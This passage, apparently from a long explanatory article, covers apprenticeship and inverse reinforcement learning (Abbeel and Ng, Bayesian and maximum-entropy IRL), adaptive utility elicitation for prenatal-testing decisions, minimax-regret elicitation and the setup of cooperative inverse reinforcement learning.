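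The alternative is to mix policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its policies, so the designer can look for the mixture whose expectations are closest to the expert's. In this example, the closest mixture has the apprentice ride wildly on 59 percent of mornings and stay at home on the others. Its totals average 4.7 and 1.8, a distance of 0.82 from the courier's. This mixture meets the guarantee, although the apprentice does not ride as the courier does on any morning.

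### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version that needs no quadratic programming. It keeps track of one point, which starts at the feature expectations of the first policy. The weights are the expert's feature expectations minus this point. The algorithm computes the best policy for those weights, draws a line from the point to the new policy's feature expectations, and moves the point to the place on that line closest to the expert's feature expectations.

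For the courier, the projection method's first two rounds come out as before. In the third, the gap shrinks to 1.83, compared with 0.82 for the max-margin algorithm, because the running point has already fixed the balance between the random policy and the wild ride, whereas the max-margin algorithm can drop the random policy altogether. In Abbeel and Ng's own tests, though, the two methods converged at similar speeds, and the projection method did slightly better.

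### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

A loop of this kind might never stop, or might take so long that nobody could use it. Abbeel and Ng's first theorem rules this out. Both versions finish after a number of rounds that grows no faster than

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ).

In the proof, each round reduces the distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor as long as that distance exceeds ε.

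The second theorem concerns data. In practice the machine has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from a number m of recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice's performance is no more than ε below the expert's, whatever the true weights, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.5 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the first factor is 4/0.0025, or 1,600, and the second is ln 80, or about 4.38. Multiplying them shows that the machine needs about 7,000 demonstrations. No policy can earn more than 10 in total at this discount factor, so an error of 0.5 is 5 percent of the maximum. Halving the error would take four times as many demonstrations.

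Abbeel and Ng's driving test had 15 features and used one two-minute demonstration. For 15 features, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula requires about 77,000 demonstrations.

The gap is so large because the theorem gives the number of demonstrations that is enough in the worst case. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for an expert so erratic that a feature is at its maximum throughout one trajectory and at zero throughout the next. A steady driver has similar averages every time, and two minutes on a busy road include many encounters with other cars. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, later proved a bound for their own algorithm that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and believed the same analysis would apply to the projection method. Still, the driving test does not show that one demonstration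 gives the accuracy the theorem describes, because nobody had specified a true reward that Abbeel and Ng could use to measure the loss.

### The grid

Abbeel and Ng could measure it in their other experiment, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30 percent of its attempts failed and moved it in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, so typically about six did. The features recorded which region the agent was in.

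Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert's actions. The first repeated whatever the expert had done in the same cell and moved at random in cells where it had not seen the expert. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One chose each action as often as the expert had in that region, and the other always chose the expert's most frequent action there. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first method needed. The two regional methods never came that close, because the best direction can differ between cells of the same region. The algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions carried rewards.

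The apprentice faced 64 unknown weights, while the method that copied cell by cell had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells. But the apprentice also knew how the grid responded to each action, which the copying methods did not use, and the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the apprentice's features. The experiment therefore shows how much the method can save when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

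### Five ways to drive

For the driving test, Abbeel and Ng built a simulator in which the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can take any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because it cannot slow down, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the features record which lane or verge the car is on, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

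One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles. "Nice" avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right, and "nasty" hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid hitting anyone. "Right lane nasty" drove on the right verge and came back onto the road to hit cars. "Middle lane" stayed in the middle and hit any car in the way. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and Abbeel and Ng then picked a policy by inspection. They judged that the algorithm had reproduced the style every time. The percentages below are shares of driving time.

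| Style | In collision: teacher / apprentice | In right lane: teacher / apprentice | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 59.8 / 60.4 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.009 |

The apprentice that learned the "nasty" driving style spent slightly more of its time hitting cars than its teacher had. The method does not favour good driving over bad, and Abbeel and Ng included unsafe styles to test whether it could copy them too.

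Abbeel and Ng noted that the learned weights generally made intuitive sense, but added that their theory guarantees nothing about them. For example, the "right lane nasty" and "middle lane" teachers both spent 6 percent of their time in collisions, the first deliberately and the second through indifference. The weight on collisions is clearly positive for the first and almost zero for the second, so here the algorithm distinguished a goal from a side effect, which a count of crashes could not have done.

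### Performance without values

The other weights for the "middle lane" style show why that warning matters. The middle lane has a weight of 0.81, the left lane −0.28 and the right lane −0.51, while the left verge has −0.01 and the right verge −0.02. The teacher had spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane, and so had shown no preference among the alternatives. The differences between their weights are harmless while the middle lane is open, because the apprentice stays in it regardless. But if roadworks closed that lane, a car that maximised this reward function would drive on the verge rather than in either of the other lanes, leaving aside the weights on distance to other cars.

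Abbeel and Ng wrote that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward function, and that its guarantees depend only on matching feature expectations. This is a strength for someone who wants a car that drives like its teacher on the same kind of road, but someone who wants to learn the teacher's values cannot tell from the theorem whether the algorithm has found them. The guarantee applies only to the decision process in which the expert gave the demonstration, not to the new circumstances for which Ng and Russell had wanted reward functions.

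The apprentice also inherits the expert's failures. The 2004 paper describes its expert as trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". But as Syed and Schapire pointed out, an apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations is only guaranteed to perform close to the expert's level, whether that is good or bad. If someone wants help with her tax return because she always gets it wrong, an apprentice that learns to match her performance won't help.

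Syed and Schapire's own algorithm can do better than the expert. They treated learning as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice do as badly as possible compared with the expert. The apprentice can always at least match the expert. To do better, it needs the designer to say in advance whether more of each feature is good or bad. If she says that speed is good and jolts are bad, and a ride with totals of 6 and 0.5 is possible, the apprentice can beat the courier's 5 and 1 whatever the exact weights. It can even choose a cautious policy when there is no expert to watch. However, the improvement comes from what the designer already knew about the courier's wishes, which the demonstrations could not have supplied.

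### Experts who make mistakes

Imperfect experts can also keep the loop from learning a useful reward function. Suppose the courier rides a little more roughly, with a total of 2 for jolts instead of 1. A suitable mixture of the random policy, the wild ride and staying at home now has exactly his feature expectations, so the apprentice can match his performance. But no choice of weights gives him a higher score than all three, so the widest margin in step 2 is zero. The algorithm can reach that margin by setting both weights to zero, which makes the learned reward zero everywhere. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of apprenticeship learning with suboptimal experts.

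One remedy, maximum margin planning (2006), allows some alternatives to score better than the expert's behavior but imposes a penalty when they do. Two other successors had more influence on later work. Both assume that the expert usually chooses well, rather than always choosing the best option.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each of the expert's actions as evidence. They assumed that the expert chooses by the same softmax formula as the people in Rust's model, with α in place of 1/σ. The probability that she takes action a in state s is then proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, and alignment researchers call a person who behaves this way "Boltzmann-rational" and usually write β for α. The parameter α measures confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. When α is zero, she chooses at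 random, and as α grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best action. In between, she makes mistakes, but the more value a mistake loses, the less often she makes it.

Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions, and then by a prior probability for each reward function, gives a posterior distribution by Bayes' rule. For example, a courier passes the same junction four times and takes the smooth detour three times and the cobbled shortcut once. He either minds jolts, which makes the detour worth 2 and the shortcut 1, or cares only about speed, which reverses the values. An observer who starts with even odds and sets α at 1 ends up 88 percent sure that he minds jolts. With α at 0.1 she is only 55 percent sure, because she expects him to choose almost at random. If she assumed that he always chose the better road, she would have to reject both hypotheses, because he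 would take both roads only if he valued them equally.

Ramachandran and Amir separated two tasks that the 2004 paper had brought together: apprenticeship learning, where the machine needs a good policy, and reward learning, where the goal is the reward function itself. They gave preference elicitation as an example of reward learning. The posterior over reward functions can be used for both tasks. For apprenticeship learning, they proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. A machine can therefore act sensibly while it is still unsure what the expert wants, much as Dewey's value learner would do four years later. They also showed that the 2000 algorithm is a special case of their approach, which picks the most probable reward function when the expert is perfect and the prior favours rewards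 near zero.

Keeping a whole distribution takes a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that researchers had so far applied the Bayesian method only to fairly simple problems, such as small ones with a finite number of states.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) kept the 2004 requirement that the learner's feature expectations match the expert's. They objected, however, that many policies and mixtures of policies satisfy it, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no principled way to choose among them. They chose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the expert's feature expectations and is otherwise as random as possible. When each action has only one possible result, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(w · f), where w is the reward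 weights and f is the path's feature totals, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely. The 2004 performance guarantee still applies because the feature expectations match.

The two formulas look alike but can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first turn. Under the 2007 formula, a driver picks each first turn with probability one half, so the route with its own first turn gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. Under the 2008 formula, each route gets a third. An observer who uses the wrong formula could infer that the driver prefers some routes when the difference comes only from the street layout.

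Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. When the model was given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, its most likely route matched 78.8 percent of the distance the driver covered. The action-by-action formula reached 77.3 percent, maximum margin planning 75.3 percent, and a program that predicted the fastest route 72.4 percent. The gains are modest, but the data came from working drivers with habits and errors, whereas the 2004 tests used an optimal program and a researcher in a simulator.

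When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 method needs an approximation, which Gleave and Toyer show can lead to risk-seeking behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this problem by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described this version as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

The noisy-choice model has outlasted the algorithms that introduced it to the field. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from people's comparisons of the models' answers, still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. The noisy-choice model covers only one kind of imperfection, in which a person knows what she wants but sometimes fails to choose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which cites the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959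 work for the formula, points out that the model does not describe learning, and has to assume separately that the person's estimates approach the truth over time.

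## How did utility elicitation decide what to ask?

Researchers on utility elicitation let a program ask people what they prefer. One question would have shown whether Abbeel and Ng's "middle lane" teacher preferred the right lane to the verge. Asking removes some of the guesswork about what behaviour means, but people answer only so many questions before they tire or leave. Between 1998 and 2003, computer scientists at Stanford and Toronto worked out how a program could pick the few questions that matter most for the decision.

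### The standard gamble

The basic question comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who measured how much a person values an outcome by the risks she would run for something better. An interviewer sets the best possible outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. To find the utility of an outcome in between, he offers her a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. She will take the gamble when p is close to 1 and refuse it when p is close to 0. At some value of p she does not mind which she gets, and then

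U(outcome) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical version of the standard gamble. A person imagines living with a condition that limits her in some specific way, and is offered a new pill that would cure her with probability p and otherwise kill her painlessly. If she would take the pill when the chance of a cure is above 85 percent and refuse it below that, her utility for life with the condition is 0.85.

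Few people can name such a number on demand, so interviewers vary p until the answer changes, which takes several questions for each outcome. Some halve the range each time and some alternate between high and low values, but most lower p a little at a time. The last questions, near the point of indifference, are the hardest to answer and produce the most errors.

### Why nobody can ask about everything

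Chajewska, Koller and Parr wanted to advise pregnant women on tests for Down's syndrome. The two available tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, both carry a risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling has the higher risk, but it is more accurate and can be done earlier in the pregnancy. A woman has to decide which test to have, if any, and whether to continue the pregnancy once she knows the result. The model has 108 outcomes, which are all the combinations of three possibilities for testing, two for the condition of the fetus, three for the pregnancy (no loss, miscarriage or termination), three for what she knew about the fetus, and two for whether she later has another successful pregnancy.

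In a companion paper, *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) report that interviewers in this field got through about ten outcomes an hour. At that rate, 108 outcomes would take nearly eleven hours, and the 66 left after the model was simplified would take more than six. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

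Doctors often skipped the interview and used one utility function for everyone. Chajewska, Koller and Parr say the advice that all women over 35 should have a prenatal test came from this practice. In their model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so the same advice could not suit everybody.

Decision analysts had long shortened interviews by breaking an outcome into parts. Boutilier's (2014) slides for a University of Toronto course, *2534 Lecture 3*, use the example of a car. A buyer might give colour a weight of 0.2, the number of doors 0.3 and engine power 0.5. If a red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1, 1 and 0.7 on these, its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35, or 0.85. The analyst asks about each colour and each engine instead of every possible car.

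This works only if the value of one part does not depend on the others, which is often false in medicine. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, point out that a woman who has miscarried will generally want to conceive again, but that nobody can assume this of a woman who has not. More flexible formulas allow for such connections, but people find it hard to say which formula describes them.

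Even an endless interview might not produce the right numbers, because the answers depend on the method. The women in the prenatal data had valued the same outcomes by the standard gamble and on a visual analog scale, a line on which a person marks how good or bad an outcome would be. The two methods are known to give very different values, so Chajewska and Koller treated the results as two separate databases. The order in which the interviewer varies p also affects the final number.

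One cause is that people misjudge probabilities. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed a method that works despite this, though it requires a few more questions and more complicated gambles. Other causes have nothing to do with probability. Boutilier's slides describe an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with numbers above 50 bid 60 to 120 percent more than the others. An irrelevant number might also change the risk at which someone would take the pill.

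Choosing better questions can't do much to reduce these biases, but it can shorten the interview. The 1998 paper took a first step by starting from the decision to be made. Its model allowed 18 testing strategies, but only four were best for any of the 55 women with complete utilities. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues therefore grouped women who were best served by the same strategy, and built a tree of yes-or-no questions to assign each new patient to a group. Some questions ask her to compare two outcomes. Others are standard gambles at a fixed p, so she never has to name her point of indifference. A full interview covered 22 outcomes, while the tree needed at most six questions for a teenager and five for a 45-year-old woman.

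They judged the advice by its utility loss, which is the expected utility of the woman's best strategy minus that of the recommended one, both calculated with her own utilities. But the program had no estimate of this loss. If a woman's preferences resembled nobody's in the database, it would still assign her to one of the groups and recommend a strategy without indicating any extra uncertainty.

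### A probability for every utility function

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (the same Ron Parr who had worked with Russell) dealt with this by treating the utility of each outcome as a random variable. The program keeps a probability distribution over the utility functions a patient might have. Before the first question, this distribution is the prior, which the program estimates from the utilities of earlier patients. The idea that a decision-maker may be unsure of her own utilities was older. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, traces it to Cyert and DeGroot, and writes that it had received little attention since. The advance in 2000 was to use the uncertainty to choose questions, in a loop:

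1. Find the best strategy given the current distribution.
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending it now. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, stop and recommend it.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and go back to step 1.

The first step is easier than it looks. If P(o | s) is the probability of outcome o under strategy s, averaging the strategy's expected utility over all the utility functions the patient might have gives

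average EU(s) = sum over o of P(o | s) × (mean utility of o).

The program can therefore act as if the mean utilities were the patient's real ones. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 result about acting on an average reward function depends on the same property of sums.

For the third step, the program needs to put a number on a question before it hears the answer. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision:

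P(yes) × EU(best strategy after yes) + P(no) × EU(best strategy after no) − EU(best strategy now).

Suppose a patient faces the earlier choice between surgery and a drug that brings partial relief, but surgery now has a 60 percent chance of a cure and a 40 percent chance of harm. If a cure has utility 1 and harm has utility 0, surgery has an expected utility of 0.6. The patient's utility for partial relief, u, is unknown, and the program treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The drug's expected utility is therefore 0.5, so without any questions the program would recommend surgery.

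The program could ask whether u is above 0.6. She will say yes with probability 0.4, in which case u averages 0.8 and she should take the drug. Otherwise she should still have the surgery. The expected utility with this question is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the question is worth 0.08. If the program instead asks whether u is above 0.3, she will say yes with probability 0.7. Her average u is then 0.65, just enough to make the drug the better choice. The expected utility is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.635, and the question is worth only 0.035. For any dividing point x between 0.2 and 1, the value works out as

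0.08 − (x − 0.6)²/2.

Below 0.2 it is zero, because even a yes leaves surgery ahead.

The best dividing point is 0.6, where the drug and surgery are equally good. With the question at 0.3, a patient whose u is 0.4 would say yes and get the drug, although surgery is better for her. Moving the dividing point to 0.6 gives every patient the treatment that is better for her. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best question about any outcome always lies at a point where two strategies are equally good, provided the utilities of different outcomes are independent. This makes the search manageable, because the program has to check only these points rather than every p between 0 and 1 that a standard gamble could use. The number of strategies that can be best as one utility varies is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, and the program must go through those nodes anyway to find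 the best strategy.

When only one utility is unknown, the best question amounts to asking the patient which treatment she wants. Mathematics becomes useful when each strategy can lead to dozens of outcomes with different probabilities, too many for anyone to weigh in her head. The most important question then depends on the circumstances. For teenagers, the question trees in the 1998 paper began with how a woman would feel about forgoing testing and having a child with Down's syndrome. Teenagers' babies so rarely have the condition that only an extreme answer would change the advice. For women of 45, attitudes to miscarriage and abortion mattered most.

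A question that cannot change the decision has no value, however much it reveals about the person. In *Entropy methods for adaptive utility elicitation*, Abbas (2004) worked out a different rule, which is to ask whatever most reduces the uncertainty about her utilities, measured by entropy. For u between 0 and 1, this means asking whether u is above 0.5. If surgery had a 90 percent chance of a cure, that question would waste her time, since a patient who said yes would have an average u of 0.75 and should still have the surgery. Value of information suits an interviewer who has a particular decision to make, while entropy is better when the utilities are wanted for many later decisions.

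This rule would partly fix a problem Soares later worried about, in which a machine asks about wind patterns first and about brains too late. A machine following the rule would skip any question whose answer could not change its actions. But it would also skip questions about brains if its prior gave no weight to the possibility that brains matter.

The program uses simulation to estimate expected loss, which determines when it stops asking questions. It draws many utility functions from its current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages what the patient would lose by following the current recommendation instead. In the example, the expected loss starts at 0.08. Either answer to the question about 0.6 reduces it to zero. A yes to the question about 0.3 reduces it only to about 0.064, so a program with a threshold below that would have to ask again.

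### Fifty-one women

The experiment on prenatal testing used the utility functions of 51 women whom Miriam Kuppermann and her colleagues had interviewed for an earlier study, while the women were deciding about testing. Chajewska and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation: they divided the functions into five groups, estimated the prior from four, tried the program on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. They did this for every possible age of the mother, assuming that her age did not affect her wishes, and with both a looser and a tighter threshold for the expected loss. The ranges below cover the different ages.

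| Threshold | Average number of questions | Fewest / most | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 2 / 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Tighter | 5.9–9.0 | 3 / 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

These are very few questions for a model with 108 outcomes, and they were also fairly easy. The first question was on average 0.41 from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, and the average distance over 20 questions was 0.21. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than stop too soon.

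Some women still get bad advice, because the threshold limits only the expected loss, averaged over all the women who might have given the same answers, and not the loss for any one of them. Utilities in this model run from 0, for the woman's own death, to 1, for a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy. A loss of 0.28 is therefore as bad as replacing the best outcome with a gamble that carries a 28 percent chance of death and otherwise gives the best outcome.

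The program took its answers from the utilities the women had already given Kuppermann's interviewers, rather than questioning the women itself, so the test could not show whether a shorter interview produces better answers, as Chajewska and colleagues hoped. The saving also looks larger compared with all 108 outcomes than with the 22 the interviewers had asked about, though each of those 22 had taken a series of questions. With data from only 51 women, the researchers could not learn how utilities for different outcomes are related, so they used a prior that treats each outcome separately. They thought, however, that a woman's feelings about one outcome involving Down's syndrome would probably help predict her feelings about another.

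### Planning several questions ahead

The program in the 2000 paper looks only one question ahead. It chooses each question as if it had to decide right after the answer, so it may miss questions that are useful only in combination. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which the program would ask no questions.

We can picture his abstract example as six towns around a lake. A traveller loves two neighbouring towns, each with a utility of about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, each with a utility of about 0.05. The program does not know which pair she loves. There are six tours, one for each neighbouring pair, and each tour is equally likely to end in either town of its pair. The right tour is therefore worth about 0.95, but one chosen at random is worth only about 0.35. She can also go to a resort, which is worth about 0.75.

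Suppose the program asks whether she loves the sixth town. If she does, the pair is either the fifth and sixth or the sixth and first. Either tour has an even chance of being exactly right, worth 0.95, or half right, worth 0.5, so it averages 0.725, still less than the resort. If she says no, the best tour is worth only 0.5. Neither answer changes the decision, and the same is true of every other town, so each question has a value of zero. The one-step program therefore sends her to the resort without asking anything. Yet three well-chosen questions are always enough to find the pair. If each question subtracts 0.02 and she never answers wrongly, asking them leaves her with about 0.90 on average.

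Boutilier's solution was to treat the interview itself as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The program's beliefs are its probability distribution P over utility functions. At each step it can either ask a question q, which costs c(q), or make a decision d, which ends the process and earns a reward equal to the user's expected utility from d. The value of holding the beliefs P is then the larger of two quantities:

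the best expected utility from deciding now,

and the maximum over questions q of −c(q) + γ × [ sum over answers r of P(r) × V(P after hearing r) ].

The second quantity includes V, the value of the resulting beliefs, so it also accounts for the value of all later questions. With this formula, the program needs no separate stopping threshold, because it stops when no further question is worth the burden of asking it.

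In this model, answers may be wrong. A yes to "is u above 0.6?" permanently rules out every lower value in the 2000 paper, but only makes those values less probable in Boutilier's program. If the patient choosing between the drug and surgery answers wrongly 3 percent of the time, as users did in his experiments, the question about 0.6 is worth 0.072 instead of 0.08. Ignoring discounting, it is then worth asking at a cost of 0.02 but not at 0.08, both costs he used in his examples.

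The problem can't be solved exactly because both the possible utility functions and the possible questions form a continuum. Boutilier instead computed an approximate value function in advance, so that a program could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second during the interview. For a small problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of this preparation took about 3.3 hours. He described the results as preliminary and reported that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too loose. On the seven-outcome problem, it found useful sequences of questions but sometimes kept asking after it had enough information to decide.

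He also noted that a seller could use the same kind of interview to predict what a customer will buy and increase his profit, and that a customer who realised this might want to hide her preferences. In the basic model, the user has no reason to hide them, because the program's reward is the user's own utility.

### Doing without a prior

Both methods need a prior over utility functions. A hospital may be able to base one on records of earlier patients, but a new travel website has no comparable data. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier (2003) still asked questions but made the final decision without probabilities over utility functions. Their program keeps only a set C of utility functions that fit the answers so far. At first C might include every function with values between 0 and 1, and each answer to a standard gamble raises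 the lower limit or reduces the upper limit on one of those values.

The regret of a decision d, if the user's utility function is u, is what she loses by not getting her best decision:

R(d, u) = [ maximum over d′ of EU(d′, u) ] − EU(d, u).

This regret is the same quantity as the earlier utility loss. The maximum regret of d is its largest regret over all u in C, and the program recommends the decision whose maximum regret is smallest. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, describe this as choosing against an adversary who may pick any utility function for the user that is consistent with everything she has said.

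For the patient whose u lies somewhere between 0 and 1, surgery is worth 0.6. If she has surgery, her regret is greatest when u is 1, because the drug would have been better by 0.4. If she takes the drug, her regret is greatest when u is 0, because surgery would have been better by 0.6. The program recommends surgery, which limits her regret to 0.4. If it asks whether u is above 0.6, either answer reduces the maximum regret to zero. If it asks whether u is above 0.3 and she says yes, the drug becomes the safer choice, but it could still be worse than surgery by 0.3. The program therefore asks about 0.6, which is also the question that maximises value of information.

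The two approaches behave differently once the prior is informative. Suppose earlier patients all valued partial relief at between 0.5 and 1, spread evenly. The Bayesian program calculates an expected u of 0.75 and recommends the drug. The expected loss from this recommendation is only 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.02 the program asks nothing, which saves nearly everyone a question. But a new patient who minds her remaining symptoms far more, with a u of 0.1, loses 0.5 by following the advice. The minimax program does not use the earlier patients' values. It would ask her about 0.6 and recommend surgery, but it would also ask all the patients for whom the question was unnecessary.

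A worst-case rule for decisions does not make a good rule for choosing questions. Wang and Boutilier tried three rules for choosing questions. Suppose there are three treatments, each with one certain result whose utility could be anything from 0 to 1. Whichever treatment is chosen might be worthless while another is perfect, so the maximum regret is 1. The program asks whether the utility of the first result is above some value x. A yes reduces the maximum regret to 1 − x, because the first treatment is now known to be worth more than x. A no leaves it at 1, because nothing is known about the other two, so a rule that judges questions by their worst answer gives this question no value.

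The first rule picks the question with the best worst-case improvement. Here every question has an answer that improves nothing, so the program stops without asking any. The second averages the improvement from the two answers. This average is largest when x is 1, so the program asks whether the result's utility is above 1, the maximum. The answer is always no, so the program learns nothing and repeats the question. The third, maximum expected improvement, weights each answer by its probability, treating all remaining utility functions as equally likely. With this rule the program asks about 0.5, where each answer has an even chance and the expected regret falls from 1 to 0.75. Wang and Boutilier proved that while any regret remains, some question has a positive expected improvement, so this rule never gets stuck.

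In their tests, the program bid for three goods on sale at the same time in different markets, with 27 possible combinations of bids and eight possible bundles of goods. They ran 40 trials with random utility functions. The worst-case rule stalled after at most five questions, when its guaranteed limit on regret still averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averaging rule reduced the limit to 0.18 after 40 questions, and the third rule brought it below 0.1 within 20. The user's actual regret was much smaller, under 0.1 after five questions and close to zero after 20, because the limit allowed for the worst possible utility function and the trials used random ones.

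The third rule does use a probability distribution, but only to choose questions. If the distribution is wrong, the program may ask more questions, but its guarantee still holds. Wang and Boutilier tested the rule on flights from Toronto to San Francisco, with simulated travellers whose utilities were fairly similar. When the distribution roughly reflected this similarity, the program found the best flight within four questions in every trial. When the distribution wrongly treated all utility functions as equally likely, regret still fell quickly.

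The guarantee holds only if the true utility function is in C, and one wrong answer can exclude it. Suppose a patient has a u of 0.9 but misunderstands the question about 0.6 and says no. She will get surgery and a guarantee that she has lost nothing, although she has lost 0.3. Wang and Boutilier left inconsistent answers to later work, although Boutilier's POMDP had already allowed for them.

Both approaches also need a common scale for different utility functions. Boutilier mentions this problem in a footnote on averaging. If the designer multiplied every number under the clean-floor hypothesis by ten, the household robot that chose to sweep would vacuum instead, although the owner's choices under that hypothesis would be the same. Minimax regret has the same problem because it compares regrets under different utility functions. The usual solution is to set the best outcome at 1 and the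 worst at 0 for everybody. In the prenatal model, this meant including the woman's own death among the outcomes, which was presumed to be equally bad for all women.

The designers also always listed the possible outcomes before the interview began. The prenatal model has five attributes, and none covers how a birth would affect the children a woman already has. If she cares most about that, none of the program's questions will address it. The program can reduce its expected loss or maximum regret to zero and still give her the wrong advice.

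## What did cooperative inverse reinforcement learning take from the older work, and what did it change?

In the older work, the person either behaved as if nobody were watching, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or answered whatever the program asked, as in an elicitation interview. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gave her a more active role. It defines the problem of aligning a robot's values with a person's as a game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the person is a player with a strategy of her own. Safety was now a stated motive, and the paper begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

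### Why watching is not enough

The simplest plan is to let a robot watch someone, infer her reward function and maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this. The first is that a robot that adopts her reward function as its own will pursue her goals for itself. Her behaviour in the morning often shows that she wants coffee, and the robot will then try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise her reward, so that watching her changes only its beliefs about what that involves. Dewey's value learner had much the same structure, though the 2016 paper does not cite him.

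The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, and efficient behaviour can be a poor lesson. If she makes her coffee in the quickest way, the robot never learns where she keeps the spare supplies or what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate. A good teacher would stop to explain such things, and the robot might ask what a button does or try making a cup itself, even if it does so badly, but the older framework had no place for explanations, questions or practice.

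Dylan Hadfield-Menell later discussed the paper on AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI. He called the coffee problem minor, but thought the crucial point was that people behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. Designers of AI systems do this too, since they choose what to show a system with its later behaviour in mind.

### The game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, and extends the Markov decision process as little as possible. Each player has a set of actions, and what happens next depends on both players' choices. The other changes are:

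- a set Θ of reward parameters θ, each of which stands for something the human might want;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ, and only the human observes θ. The human and the robot then act, and each sees the other's actions. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not observe it, since it could otherwise use it to work out θ. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the game does not specify either aim.

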